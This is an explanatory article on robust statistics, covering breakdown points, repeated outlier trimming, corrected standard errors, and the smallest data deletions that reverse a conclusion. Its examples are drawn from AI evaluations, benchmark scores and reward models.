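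Computation can be a serious obstacle. Leroy and Rousseeuw's program draws random subsets with as many observations as the model has coefficients, *p*, fits each subset exactly, and keeps the fit with the smallest median squared residual. If half the data are bad, the program needs about 3 × 2^*p* subsets for a 95% chance of drawing at least one clean subset, which is about 50 subsets for four coefficients and 3 million for 20.

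### The cost when the data are clean

Robust estimators are usually less precise than standard ones when the data are clean. Statisticians measure this loss using efficiency, the lowest achievable variance divided by the variance of the estimator in use. For normally distributed data, the mean has an efficiency of 100% and the median 64%, so the median of 1,000 clean measurements is about as precise as the mean of 640.

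A high breakdown point does not have to cost that much. Rousseeuw gives Huber's estimator an efficiency of 95% when the cutoff is 1.345 standard deviations, and it has the same 50% breakdown point as the median. A trimmed mean that drops a quarter of the data at each end does worse on both counts, with a breakdown point of 25% and an efficiency of about 84%. (Rousseeuw's slides print 95% for this trimmed mean, but their own variance formula gives the lower figure.)

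For least median of squares, Leroy and Rousseeuw recover some precision with a second step. They use the robust fit to identify observations whose residuals fall beyond the 2.5 cutoff, give those a weight of zero, and run ordinary least squares on the rest. About 98% of normally distributed residuals fall inside the cutoff, so this step removes few good observations. It still deletes data, but the bad observations have much less influence on which observations are removed.

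According to He's comment on Davies and Gather, there is usually no good reason to aim for the highest possible breakdown point, because an analyst has to balance it against the estimator's other qualities.

### A 50% breakdown point does not permit deleting half the data

The breakdown point is defined in terms of bad values that stay in the dataset alongside the good ones, not observations that an analyst deletes. Deletion cannot make a mean or median break down in this sense, because the mean or median of the remaining data still lies within the range of the original data. In the earlier evaluation with 600 passes in 1,000 runs, deleting the 400 failures would raise the pass rate from 60% to 100% without causing breakdown.

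An estimate can also be badly wrong well before it breaks down. With four overwritten entries, the median in the table has not yet broken down by the formal definition, but it has risen to 12.84, which corresponds to an income of about $377,000. The original median corresponds to about $21,500.

Smaller amounts of contamination cause smaller errors, but these can still change a conclusion. For a large sample of normally distributed data with a share ε of contamination, Rousseeuw gives the largest possible shift in the median as

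Φ⁻¹(1 / (2 − 2ε)) standard deviations

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. The shift can reach 0.07 standard deviations with 5% contamination, 0.14 with 10%, 0.43 with 25% and 0.97 with 40%. No other translation-equivariant location estimator has a smaller worst case. If a model's scores vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, 10% contamination could move its median score by 1.4 points, which would be enough to reverse a one-point lead over a rival.

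Regression estimates based on residuals alone are especially sensitive to small amounts of contamination. *A local breakdown property of robust tests in linear regression* shows that every such estimate has a breakdown slope of zero, even if its breakdown point is as high as one-half. A slope of zero means that, as the error gets smaller, the contamination needed to cause it shrinks faster than the error does. Loh calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion", and it is probably most useful for ruling out estimators that a single bad record can ruin.

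### Failure rates and decision thresholds

A failure rate always lies between 0 and 1, so under the classical definition it never breaks down, however many records are wrong. Robust alternatives to the mean don't help much, because in pass–fail data they discount the rarer outcome as an outlier. If 5 of 980 runs contain a failure, the median is no failure, and a trimmed mean that drops a quarter of the runs at each end gives a failure rate of zero.

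Tied values can also spoil robust measures of spread, which analysts need to decide which residuals are large. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives an example of 11 numbers, five of which equal 1.3. The median absolute deviation is the median distance from the median, and it normally has a breakdown point close to 50%. But changing one of the other six numbers to 1.3 makes it zero, so its breakdown point here is 1/11. Any rule that divides residuals by this spread would then treat every value other than 1.3 as infinitely extreme. The same could happen with benchmark scores if half the tasks receive full marks.

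For a failure rate, a more useful measure is the number of records that would have to change before the decision does. In the earlier example with 5 failures in 980 kept runs, five more failures were enough to overturn the claim of "below 1%".

Ylvisaker's *Test Resistance* (1977) proposed a measure of this kind for statistical tests. A test's resistance to rejection is the smallest share of the sample that could force the test to reject its null hypothesis, whatever the other observations were. Its resistance to acceptance is the smallest share that could force it to accept. Ylvisaker suggested reporting both alongside the significance level, especially for large samples.

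Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model fails in at least 1% of runs, and the evaluator rejects it only after 299 runs without a failure. One recorded failure is enough to make the test accept the null hypothesis, so the test's resistance to acceptance is 1/299, or 0.3%. Its resistance to rejection is 100%, because every uncontrolled run might contain a failure, so the evaluator would have to control all 299 records to guarantee a clean result. But if the real data contain only one failure, mislabelling that run is enough to make the model look safe.

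The breakdown functions that He uses, which he developed with Simpson and Portnoy in 1990, start instead from a particular true distribution. The power breakdown function gives the amount of contamination that can make data from a true alternative look like the null hypothesis, and the level breakdown function gives the amount that can make data from a true null look like a given alternative.

In the failure-rate test, the alternative hypothesis is that the model fails in less than 1% of runs. If the true rate is 0.5% and all the contamination consists of false failures, the recorded rate reaches 1% when (0.01 − 0.005) / (1 − 0.005), or about 0.5%, of the records are contaminated. The worst-case tolerance for excluded runs has the same formula, because both calculations count every doubtful record as a failure.

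Errors could make a model with a true failure rate of 2% look safer than it is. If records that falsely show no failure replace others at random, they must replace half of all records to lower the measured rate to 1%. But if a grader mislabels only real failures, mislabelling 1% of all runs has the same effect.

As a test of whether the centre of a distribution has shifted, the sign test tolerates more contamination than the Wilcoxon test. In a comparison of two models, the sign test counts the tasks on which each did better, whereas the Wilcoxon test also uses the relative sizes of the differences. A test based on a robust estimate is not necessarily robust. Wald-type tests compare an estimate with its standard error, and *Bounded influence and high breakdown point testing procedures in linear models* (1994) explains that their breakdown depends on the estimated variances and covariances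 as well as on the estimate.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by adding up weighted inputs and converting the total to a probability with the function σ. *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) proves that if the original data have a finite best fit, adding any finite number of observations cannot drive the coefficients to infinity. But adding two badly placed observations per input variable can drive all the input weights towards zero, so that the model predicts nearly the same probability for every observation. With *k* inputs and *n* original observations, the breakdown point is therefore at most 2*k* / (*n* + 2*k*), which approaches zero as *n* grows.

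The most damaging observations combine extreme inputs with the wrong label. Croux and colleagues added one observation to a medical dataset of 39 and moved it further and further from the rest. The two slopes fell from 5.2 and 4.6 toward zero, and the share of correct classifications fell close to 50%, no better than guessing. This failure is hard to notice because the standard errors do not become very large, whereas they do when coefficients go to infinity. The estimates from a weighted version of the method that ignores observations with extreme inputs barely changed.

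*Robust inference with binary data* (Victoria-Feser, 2002) finds that mislabelled responses or extreme inputs can distort a standard significance test as well as the estimates. *Robust estimation for ordinal regression* (Croux, Haesbroeck and Ruwet) shows a similar lack of robustness for ordered outcomes, such as preference labels ranging from "much worse" to "much better".

### What carries over to reward models

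A linear reward model gives each response a score **w** · **f**, where **f** lists *k* measured features of the response and **w** lists their weights. If **d** is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, the Bradley–Terry probability of the label is σ(**w** · **d**). This is a logistic regression without an intercept, and the argument about shrinking slopes still works:

1. With all weights at zero, every label has a probability of 1/2, so the total loss on *N* pairs is *N* ln 2.
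2. For each feature, add two preference pairs that differ only in that feature, by a huge amount *A*, and give them opposite labels. Count these pairs in *N*.
3. If feature *j* has a weight *w*ⱼ other than zero, one of its two added pairs has a reward gap of −*A*|*w*ⱼ| and a loss of at least *A*|*w*ⱼ|.
4. If *A* is large enough, this loss alone exceeds *N* ln 2, so weights of zero would fit better. The best-fitting weights therefore approach zero as *A* grows.

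Even one pair can do this when there is only one feature. Suppose a developer has 100 pairs in which one response is one unit longer than the other, and annotators prefer the longer response in 73 of them. The best-fitting weight on length is ln(73/27), or 0.99. If the developer adds a pair in which one response is 100 units longer and the shorter one is labelled as better, the weight falls to about −0.01. The predicted probabilities for the original pairs are then close to 50%, but a system that picks the higher-scoring response would choose the shorter one every time, because the weight is negative.

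Limiting the range of the feature prevents this. If responses can differ by at most one unit, one additional label for the shorter response lowers the weight only to 0.96, and it takes 46 to reach zero. Public leaderboards that use the Bradley–Terry model have this protection automatically, because each vote compares two models and has no extreme input. (Some leaderboard researchers use "breakdown point" for the share of datasets whose removal changes a ranking, which is a different quantity.)

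Deleting labels can cause the opposite problem, as when removing badly fitting labels inflated the reward gap in the earlier example. If the developer deletes all 27 labels that favour the shorter response, there is no finite best-fitting weight, because a larger weight always fits the remaining labels better. Croux and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Andreas Christmann for the general case, in which the analyst replaces observations. The number of replacements needed to send the coefficients to infinity equals the overlap, which is the number of observations that prevent the inputs from separating the two outcomes perfectly. A developer who deletes the labels that a linear reward model fits worst is removing this overlap.

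The proof assumes fixed features, so it does not extend to a neural reward model trained end to end, which learns its own. Training such a model can change how extreme a pair is. A large network may also be able to fit one bizarre pair without much change to its scores for ordinary responses. If it can fit every label, there may be no finite best fit even with no data deleted, and the scores then depend on when the developer stops training and on any penalty for large weights.

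Different weights can also produce the same scores in a neural network, so shrinking weights would be a poor sign of breakdown. A comment by He on Davies and Gather suggests that a classification tree breaks down when it becomes no better than a random guess, and the same standard would suit a reward model. The linear argument does apply if a developer freezes the network and trains only a final linear layer with no penalty on its weights, although limits on the size of the frozen features would again limit the damage any one pair can do. If the whole network is trained, a developer can estimate its tolerance by corrupting a known share of the training labels and measuring how well the model ranks clean pairs.

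## What repeated removal of the worst-fitting points does

Analysts often clean data by deleting the points that fit worst, refitting the model, and repeating until no points stand out. Each pass removes only a few points, but the cutoff moves after every pass, so the full process can remove several times as many points as the first pass did, even when every observation is sound.

### The loop on clean data

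The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Fit a model to the data. In the simplest case, the model is just the mean.
2. Compute the residuals and their standard deviation.
3. Drop every point whose residual is more than *c* standard deviations from zero.
4. Refit the model to the remaining points and recompute the standard deviation from them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there is nothing left to drop.

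Suppose the data are a very large sample from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with no contamination at all. Cutting both tails equally leaves the mean at 0, so only the standard deviation changes. If the loop has kept the points between −*k* and *k*, their variance is

*v*(*k*) = 1 − 2*k*φ(*k*) / (2Φ(*k*) − 1)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the share of the distribution below a given point. To derive this, integrate *x*²φ(*x*) by parts from −*k* to *k*, which gives 2Φ(*k*) − 1 − 2*k*φ(*k*), and divide by the share of points kept, 2Φ(*k*) − 1. The next cutoff is then *c*√*v*(*k*).

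With *c* = 2, the first pass cuts at *k* = 2. At that cutoff, φ is 0.0540 and the share kept is 0.9545, so the variance falls to 1 − 0.2160/0.9545 = 0.774 and the standard deviation to 0.880. The second pass therefore cuts closer to the mean, at 2 × 0.880 = 1.76 original standard deviations.

| Pass | Cutoff, in true standard deviations | Total removed | Standard deviation of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
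| 1 | 2.00 | 4.6% | 0.880 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 7.9% | 0.822 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 10.0% | 0.789 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 11.5% | 0.769 |
| 5 | 1.54 | 12.4% | 0.755 |
| Limit | 1.45 | 14.7% | 0.726 |

The loop settles at a fixed point, a cutoff *k* that reproduces itself. This requires *k* = *c*√*v*(*k*), or equivalently *k*²/*v*(*k*) = *c*². Johansen and Nielsen (2016) show in *Analysis of the Forward Search using some new results for martingales* that this ratio approaches 3 as *k* shrinks to zero. For normal data, the ratio increases with *k*, so a positive cutoff can satisfy the equation only if *c* is greater than √3, about 1.73. Otherwise, the only fixed point is zero and the loop keeps deleting points.

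The threshold is √3 standard deviations because a narrow slice around the peak of a normal curve is almost flat, and the ends of a flat distribution lie √3 standard deviations from its centre. Any cutoff below that trims those ends and leaves a narrower flat slice, which the next round trims again.

| Cutoff *c* | Removed in one pass | Removed when the loop settles | Final cutoff, in true standard deviations |
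|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.4% | Everything | 0 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 14.7% | 1.45 |
| 2.5 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.34 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.31% | 2.95 |

Five passes at *c* = 1.5 remove more than half the data. In a real sample, the loop would stop when the few remaining points all lay within the cutoff. The conventional 10% cutoff of 1.645 is below √3, so an analyst who expects to remove a tenth of the data could remove nearly all of it.

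*Asymptotic theory of outlier detection algorithms for linear time series regression models* (Johansen and Nielsen, 2015) defines a procedure's gauge as the fraction of points it wrongly flags as outliers. On clean normal data, the two-standard-deviation loop has a gauge of 14.7%, compared with 4.6% for a single pass. At three standard deviations, repetition wrongly flags almost no additional points if the data are normal.

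### Masking

The loop can also fail to delete bad data. Suppose nine runs of a coding agent took 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12 minutes, and a clock fault records a tenth run as 40. The mean of the ten is 13 minutes and the standard deviation is 9.6, so the faulty entry is 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. A loop with *c* = 2 drops it and then stops, because the other nine are close together.

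If the fault produces three entries of 40 instead of one, the mean of the 12 runs rises to 17.5 and the standard deviation to 13.6. Each faulty entry is then only 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, so the loop deletes nothing on its first pass, and repeating it doesn't help. This is called masking, in which outliers keep a detection rule from flagging one another.

Moving the bad entries further out doesn't help the loop catch them either. If a share ε of a large sample sits at a single distant value, that value is about √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations from the mean, however distant it is. A loop that removes points more than *c* standard deviations from the mean therefore misses the whole cluster once its share reaches 1/(1 + *c*²). That share is 20% for *c* = 2, 13.8% for *c* = 2.5 and 10% for *c* = 3, so the mean of the kept points has a breakdown point no higher than these figures.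 A cutoff of three standard deviations removes fewer good points than a cutoff of two, but it also fails with a smaller share of bad ones.

In *The Breakdown Points of the Mean Combined with Some Rejection Rules* (1985), Frank Hampel treated a rejection rule and the mean that follows it as a single estimator, and used breakdown points to explain how such combinations performed in simulations on randomly generated data. Common rules that measure distance in ordinary standard deviations handle several distant outliers badly, because the outliers inflate the standard deviation. Rules based on the median and the median absolute deviation do much better.

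In the example with three faulty entries, the median is 10.5 minutes and the median absolute deviation is 1.5 minutes. Dividing this deviation by 0.6745 makes it comparable with a standard deviation for normal data and gives 2.2 minutes. The entries of 40 minutes are more than 13 of these units above the median, and a cutoff of two units removes all three and keeps every good run.

A rule with *c* = 3 also can never delete anything from a sample of ten or fewer observations, because no point in a sample of *n* can be more than (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations from the mean. Among Rousseeuw's ten log incomes, the $4 million income is 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the rule would keep it.

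Repeated removal has an advantage when outliers differ greatly in size. *Robust Statistics—How Not to Reject Outliers* (Analytical Methods Committee of the Royal Society of Chemistry, 1989) discusses 24 measurements of copper in flour. Most are between 2 and 4 parts per million, but one is 5.28 and another is 28.95, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. In the full dataset, 5.28 is only 0.2 standard deviations from the mean. Removing 28.95 puts it 3.0 standard deviations away, so a second pass can find it.

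### Swamping

Bad data can also make good points look like outliers, which statisticians call swamping. Suppose six tasks have sizes 1 to 6 and each takes as many minutes as its size, but a logging fault records a seventh task with size 20 and a time of 0 minutes. The correct line through the good tasks has a slope of 1, but least squares on all seven gives a slope of −0.13 because the faulty entry's size is so extreme.

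The faulty entry is then 1.2 minutes from the line, while the correct entry for the task of size 6 is 3.0 minutes away. A routine that deletes the worst-fitting point and refits would remove the task of size 6 first, then those of sizes 5, 4 and 3. The faulty entry would remain, along with the two smallest tasks, and the slope would be −0.08.

Over those four deletions, the residual standard deviation falls from 2.2 minutes to 0.8, so anyone monitoring only that figure would think the cleaning was going well.

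### A smaller residual spread is not evidence of better data

Deleting the points with the largest residuals reduces the spread of the data, whether or not those points were wrong. On clean normal data, the loop with *c* = 2 cuts the standard deviation by 27% and the variance by 47%. An analyst who sees a fall of that size may therefore have had no bad data to remove.

In the copper example, deleting the two high readings reduces the variance from 28.1 to 0.281. Much of that reduction is legitimate if 28.95 is a recording error, and the Analytical Methods Committee agree that 28.1 unfairly describes the method's variability. But they also call outlier rejection "positively wrong" in a procedure for assessing variability, because it seriously underestimates the variance that laboratories can attain in practice, where occasional large errors are part of a method's performance.

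The result also depends on small differences near the cutoff. If the second-highest reading had been 4.77 instead of 5.28, the committee's test would have kept it, and the final variance would have been 0.387, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.62 instead of 0.53. A less extreme reading would have produced a higher estimate of variability. A Huber-type estimate gives a standard deviation of about 0.66 for either reading, as long as both are beyond its cutoff.

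A better way to check whether trimming improved a model is to set aside a random part of the data before fitting, then test the original and trimmed fits on every point in that part. Gross data errors there can still distort the average prediction error, so the analyst may need to compare median errors as well.

### Variants with guarantees

Researchers have proved useful properties for several versions of the loop, but the proofs depend on different assumptions about the starting fit, the bad data and the good data.

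**Concentration steps.** Least trimmed squares fixes the number of points to keep, *h*, instead of a cutoff, and minimizes the sum of the *h* smallest squared residuals. Its concentration steps alternate between selecting the *h* points with the smallest squared residuals and refitting the model to them by least squares. Neither operation can increase the sum of the kept squared residuals, because selecting minimizes it for the current fit and refitting minimizes it for the current points. There are finitely many sets of *h* points, so the process must stop.

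Repeated removal can stop at the wrong set of points. In the seven-task example, suppose the analyst keeps six points and starts from the fit to all seven. The first step excludes the good task of size 6. After refitting, that task is still the furthest from the line, so the process ends with a sum of squares of 13.3. If the analyst starts instead from a line through any two good tasks, the first step excludes the faulty entry and the sum of squares is zero. Analysts therefore try many random starts and keep the result with the smallest sum.

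The **iterated Huber-skip estimator** keeps a fixed cutoff but corrects for the shrinkage that trimming causes. *Asymptotic theory for iterated one-step Huber-skip estimators* (Johansen and Nielsen, 2011) makes this correction by dividing the variance of the kept residuals by the value of *v* for clean data. With *c* = 2, the standard deviation after the first pass is 0.880, and dividing by 0.880 restores it to 1. The next pass then cuts at two true standard deviations again, so the loop removes 4.6% of clean normal data however many times it runs. The same correction prevents the collapse that otherwise occurs when *c* is below √3.

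*Outlier Detection in Regression Using an Iterated One-Step Approximation* (Johansen and Nielsen, 2013) proves a theorem about repeated removal when the data contain no outliers. The theorem assumes that the starting estimate already improves at the usual rate as the sample grows, and that the errors are independent draws from a known distribution with a finite fourth moment. Under these assumptions, repetition gradually removes the influence of the starting estimate. With normal errors and a cutoff of *c* = 1.96, each pass reduces the starting error's contribution to the fitted coefficients to about 24% of its previous size, so about 1.4% remains after three passes. The paper concludes that the result closely approximates the Huber-skip estimator, which fits the model while ignoring any further increase in a residual beyond the cutoff.

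The points' errors also need to be more concentrated near the centre than at the cutoff for repeated removal to shrink the error in the starting fit. Johansen and Nielsen show that the error in the fit does not shrink when the points' errors are spread evenly over an interval. In that case, moving the cutoffs slightly adds as many points at one end as it removes at the other, which carries the old error into the new fit.

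Jiao (2026), in *A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression*, extends the theory to the two-stage method that economists often use to estimate causal effects. The method relies on an instrumental variable, which shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Jiao also assumes no outliers, symmetric errors of a known form and a well-behaved initial estimate. These results establish how much harm trimming does when the data are clean, but they don't show that the loop can find bad data. Jiao warns that starting from the full sample is not very robust to observations with extreme inputs, which is the problem in the seven-task example.

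*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) applies the idea to any model that assigns a loss to each training example. The algorithm can start from a fit to all the data. It repeatedly selects the fixed share of examples with the lowest current loss and updates the model on them.

Their main guarantee for linear models allows arbitrary errors in the outputs but none in the inputs. The share of data kept must be smaller than the clean share, and the clean share must exceed a threshold that the theorem doesn't give as a number. The inputs must also be varied enough that any sufficiently large subset can determine the coefficients. Under these conditions, each round at least halves the estimate's error, apart from a remainder due to noise in the clean data. Part of that remainder persists even with unlimited data, so the estimate comes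 close to the true coefficients only when the noise is small.

Shen and Sanghavi also analyse data that mix several groups, each with its own true relationship. If the share of data kept is smaller than one group's share and the loop starts close enough to that group's relationship, it converges towards that relationship. The other groups then look like bad data, even if they are equally genuine. A low loss shows that a point fits the current model, but establishing that the model is the right one requires separate evidence.

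The case for using the method on neural networks is mostly experimental. In tests with image classifiers and image generators, including one with random errors in 40% of the image labels, models fitted clean examples better than bad ones early in training. This early difference matters because a large network may later fit the bad labels too, and their losses would then no longer stand out.

| Method | Start | Bad data | Good data |
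|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration steps | Many random starts, at least one of them good | Fewer bad points than the number dropped | No particular distribution needed for the steps to stop |
| Iterated Huber-skip | Error shrinks at the usual rate as the sample grows | None in the theorem | Independent errors with a known distribution |
| Trimmed loss, linear model | Near the target group if the data are mixed | Errors in outputs only, with a smaller share than the share dropped | Varied inputs and small noise |

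### Standard errors after trimming

Standard software treats the remaining points as if nobody had selected them. It therefore takes their reduced spread at face value and reports too small a standard error. Jiao calculates the size of this mistake for the iterated procedure with normal errors and *c* = 1.96:

- The kept residuals have only 76% of the true error variance.
- The trimmed estimate is also less precise than the full-sample estimate when the data are clean, with an efficiency of 72%.
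- The usual formula divides by the number of points kept, when it should divide by the full sample size. This partly offsets the other two mistakes.

When the worst-fitting points are removed repeatedly until no more exceed the cutoff, the analyst should multiply the reported variance by 1.74 and the standard error by 1.32. Without that adjustment, a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true value only about 86% of the time. The variance multiplier falls to 1.53 if removal stops after one pass, and to 1.17 with full iteration at a cutoff of 2.576.

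The uncorrected loop is worse. Suppose 1,000 clean benchmark scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the standard error of their mean is 0.32 points. After the two-standard-deviation loop settles, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.25, but the same large-sample theory puts the real figure at about 0.47. The analyst would report greater precision although the loop had reduced it, and the nominal 95% interval would contain the true mean only about 70% of the time.

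Jiao also gives a test of whether the trimmed and full-sample estimates differ by more than chance. For normal errors, the variance of their difference is the variance of the trimmed estimate minus that of the full-sample estimate. At *c* = 1.96 with full iteration, a change in a single coefficient must be about 1.2 full-sample standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. The test assumes clean data, so a significant result is evidence that something in the model or data is wrong, but it doesn't show which estimate answers the analyst's question.

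Jiao applied these corrections to a 2019 study by Acemoglu and colleagues, which found that democracy increases economic growth and used trimming as a robustness check. Most coefficients changed significantly after trimming. With the corrected standard errors, the trimmed estimate of democracy's effect was no longer distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

### Skewed and heavy-tailed outcomes

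The calculations so far mostly assume normal data. The loop removes far more good data when the outcome is skewed. Johansen and Nielsen note that cutting skewed errors at equal distances on both sides generally leaves errors with a nonzero mean, which biases the estimate of the centre.

Suppose the time an agent takes to finish a task follows an exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times, with a mean and standard deviation of 60 minutes. A loop that removes runs more than *c* = 3 standard deviations from the mean first drops those longer than 240 minutes, which are 1.8% of the total. Both the mean and the standard deviation then fall, and the loop settles at a cutoff of about 176 minutes after removing 5.3% of runs. All the removed runs were genuine, and removing them lowers the mean from 60 minutes to 50.

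Johansen and Nielsen handle skewed errors by setting a different cutoff on each side, so that the errors between the cutoffs average zero. This requires knowing the shape of the error distribution, which is hard to learn from data that may be contaminated. Taking logarithms can make the data more symmetric, but it changes the quantity being estimated, because the average of the logarithms does not correspond to the average time.

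When data are symmetric but heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur much more often than in a normal distribution, the loop leaves the centre unbiased but understates the spread. In a *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, the loop with *c* = 3 removes 3.6% of good data and understates the standard deviation by about 30%. The trimmed mean is probably more precise than the ordinary one, so trimming could be reasonable for estimating a typical score, but not for estimating how often extreme scores occur.

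Pass–fail results are the most extreme case. If failures make up a share *p* of all runs, each failure is √((1 − *p*)/*p*) standard deviations from the mean, the same formula as for a cluster of outliers. With *c* = 3, the loop deletes every failure if the failure rate is below 10% and none otherwise. The earlier safety evaluation had 5 failures in 980 runs, so the loop would give a failure rate of zero, as the median and the trimmed mean did.

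## The smallest set of data whose removal reverses a conclusion

Trimming removes the points that fit a model worst. An analyst can also look for the smallest set of points whose removal would reverse a particular conclusion. The size of that set shows how heavily the conclusion depends on a few observations, whether or not any of them are wrong.

### A 1% lead with a thousand votes and with a million

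Suppose 1,000 people compare two models, and model A beats model B by 505 votes to 495. Removing 11 of A's votes puts A behind, 494 to 495. This is not very surprising, because A's 10-vote lead is about a third of its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

With a million voters and the same proportions, A wins by 505,000 to 495,000. The standard error of the lead is about 1,000 votes, so the lead is ten standard errors and chance is no longer a believable explanation. But removing 10,001 of A's votes, or 1.0% of the total, still reverses the result, because the removal only has to cancel the lead, which is 1% of the votes in both elections.

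Removing votes at random is far less likely to reverse the result. If a fault deletes 10,001 of the million votes at random, it deletes nearly as many of B's votes as of A's, so A's lead falls only to about 9,900 and will almost always be within 200 votes of that figure. Even in the small election, losing 11 votes at random reverses the result only if all 11 were for A, which has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of happening.

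### Approximating the worst removal

Broderick and colleagues define the *Maximum Influence Perturbation* as the largest change in a result that an analyst can cause by removing no more than a given share of the data. The most influential set is the data whose removal causes that change. They also define the smallest share whose removal causes a change of a chosen size. In the large election, the smallest share whose removal changes the winner is 1.0%.

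The votes to remove in an election between two models are easy to identify, but in a regression the effect of removing one point depends on which others have been removed, so an exhaustive search has to try every combination. A dataset of 400 observations has about a billion subsets of four. At one second per analysis, testing them all would take more than 33 years.

Broderick and colleagues replace the search with an approximation. It applies to any estimate θ̂ that solves Σ *G*(θ̂, *d*ₙ) = 0, where *d*ₙ is the *n*th observation and *G* is a smooth function. For the mean, *G* = *d*ₙ − θ̂. Least squares and maximum likelihood estimates usually solve an equation of this form too.

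1. Give each observation a weight *w*ₙ, which is 1 if the observation stays and 0 if it goes. The estimate now solves Σ *w*ₙ*G*(θ̂, *d*ₙ) = 0 and changes as the weights change.
2. Differentiate this equation with respect to one weight, starting from the full dataset. The result is the observation's influence score, ψₙ = −*G*(θ̂, *d*ₙ) / Σ *G*′(θ̂, *d*ₘ), where *G*′ is the derivative of *G* with respect to the estimate and the sum covers all the observations. With several parameters, a matrix inverse replaces the division.
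3. Assume that the effects of removal add up, so that removing a set of observations changes the estimate by minus the sum of their scores.
4. Sort the observations by score and select those whose removal pushes the estimate furthest towards a reversal.
5. Remove them and run the original analysis again.

If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as −1, the mean in both elections is 0.01. With *N* votes, each vote for A has a score of (1 − 0.01)/*N*. The approximation therefore gives 11 removals to reverse the small election, which is correct, and 10,102 to reverse the large one, where the exact answer is 10,001. The second figure is too high because the approximation keeps dividing by the original number of votes.

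The last step matters because it checks the prediction. If the conclusion reverses in the new analysis, then removing that set does reverse it, however rough the approximation was. A smaller set may also be enough to reverse it.

### Two experiments in economics

Broderick and colleagues re-examined several experiments, including one that tested whether access to small loans raised business profits in Mexico. That study covered about 16,500 households and estimated that access lowered profits by $4.55 per fortnight, adjusted for local prices, with a standard error of $5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40. Removing 15 households, under 0.1% of the sample, produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03, with a standard error of $2.55.

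The original estimate was not distinguishable from zero, so a change of sign is not very damaging by itself. Removing the one household had a more striking effect on the standard error, which fell from $5.88 to $3.19, so about 70% of the estimated variance came from one household in 16,500.

The evidence from the other experiment was much stronger at first. In 2008, the US state of Oregon used a lottery to offer places in Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, and researchers surveyed more than 23,000 people a year later. Coverage appeared to improve all seven measures of health that Broderick and colleagues checked, mostly with *p*-values well below 0.01. For example, it raised the share of people who screened negative for depression by 7.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5. Removing 42 people (0.18%) made this result statistically insignificant, removing 123 (0.53%)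 reversed its sign, and removing 220 (0.95%) made it significant in the opposite direction.

The most robust of the seven results changed sign only after 275 data points, or 1.18%, were removed. The result for one measure of healthy days in the past month lost statistical significance after ten removals.

### Why a larger sample does not solve the problem

Broderick and colleagues show that the approximation predicts a reversal after removing a share α of the data when

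Δ / σ ≤ *T*

The signal, Δ, is the change needed to reverse the conclusion. The noise, σ, is the usual standard error multiplied by √*N*. The shape, *T*, depends on α and on how the influence scores are distributed. When α is 1%, *T* is about 0.027 for normally distributed scores and at most 0.1 for any distribution.

An estimate is significantly different from zero at the 5% level when Δ/σ is greater than 1.96/√*N*. That threshold falls towards zero as the sample grows, but *T* does not. With normally distributed scores, the two are equal at about 5,400 observations. In any larger sample, removing the worst 1% of the data can reverse a statistically significant result, because large samples let researchers detect effects that are small relative to the noise, and those effects are the easiest to reverse.

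In a simple regression, the noise is roughly the standard deviation of the residuals divided by the standard deviation of the input. Ordinary variation in the outcome is therefore enough to make a small effect reversible by removing a small share of the data.

A finding of no significant difference is fragile for the same reason. In a large enough sample, removing any fixed share of the data can make an insignificant result significant. If a developer argues that a new model is no worse than the old one because a test found no significant difference, a few well-chosen deletions could overturn that conclusion.

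Trimming outliers may not protect a conclusion either. Broderick and colleagues looked at a study of cash payments to poor households in Mexico, which also estimated the effect on better-off households in the same villages. The study's researchers had dropped better-off households with extremely high consumption. In the two main survey periods, removing three more households made the effect on the better-off statistically insignificant, and removing 0.55% or 0.70% reversed its sign. For the poor households, whose data the researchers had not trimmed, reversing the sign required removing 3.6% or 6.6%.

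### Sets that the approximation misses

The approximation can fail badly when a point has extreme inputs. In the earlier example of seven tasks, the faulty entry's extreme size pulled the slope down from 1 to −0.13, but its influence score predicts that removing it would raise the slope by only 0.07. The scores of all the points that hold the slope down add up to 0.08, so the approximation predicts that no removal can make the slope positive, although removing the faulty entry does.

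In least squares regression, the exact effect of removing one point is the predicted effect divided by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the point's leverage. Leverage measures how closely the fitted line has to follow the point, on a scale from 0 to 1. The faulty entry has a leverage of 0.94, so the true effect of removing it is about 17 times the prediction.

One point in seven is a large share of the data, and Broderick and colleagues intend their method for removing small shares. In their simulations, it was very accurate for removals below about 2.5%. However, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) found in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that the method could miss reversals that needed the removal of less than 1% of the data, even in a regression with one input and an intercept.

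Calculating the exact effect of each point doesn't fully solve the problem, because influential points can mask one another. Suppose the fault produces two identical entries instead of one. The slope is then −0.16, and removing either entry raises it only to −0.13, because the other still keeps the slope low. Adding the two exact effects gives a predicted slope of −0.09 after both entries are removed, but the actual slope is 1.

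A greedy search deals with this case. It removes the point with the largest exact effect, refits the model, and repeats. Here it removes one faulty entry, after which the other has an enormous effect and is removed next. In tests by Huang, Burt and colleagues on artificial and real data, this was the only method that never failed. It can be slow, because if a model has no shortcut formula, choosing each point to remove from 50,000 observations takes about 50,000 fits. It can also fail in principle, because it never restores a point that it removed too early.

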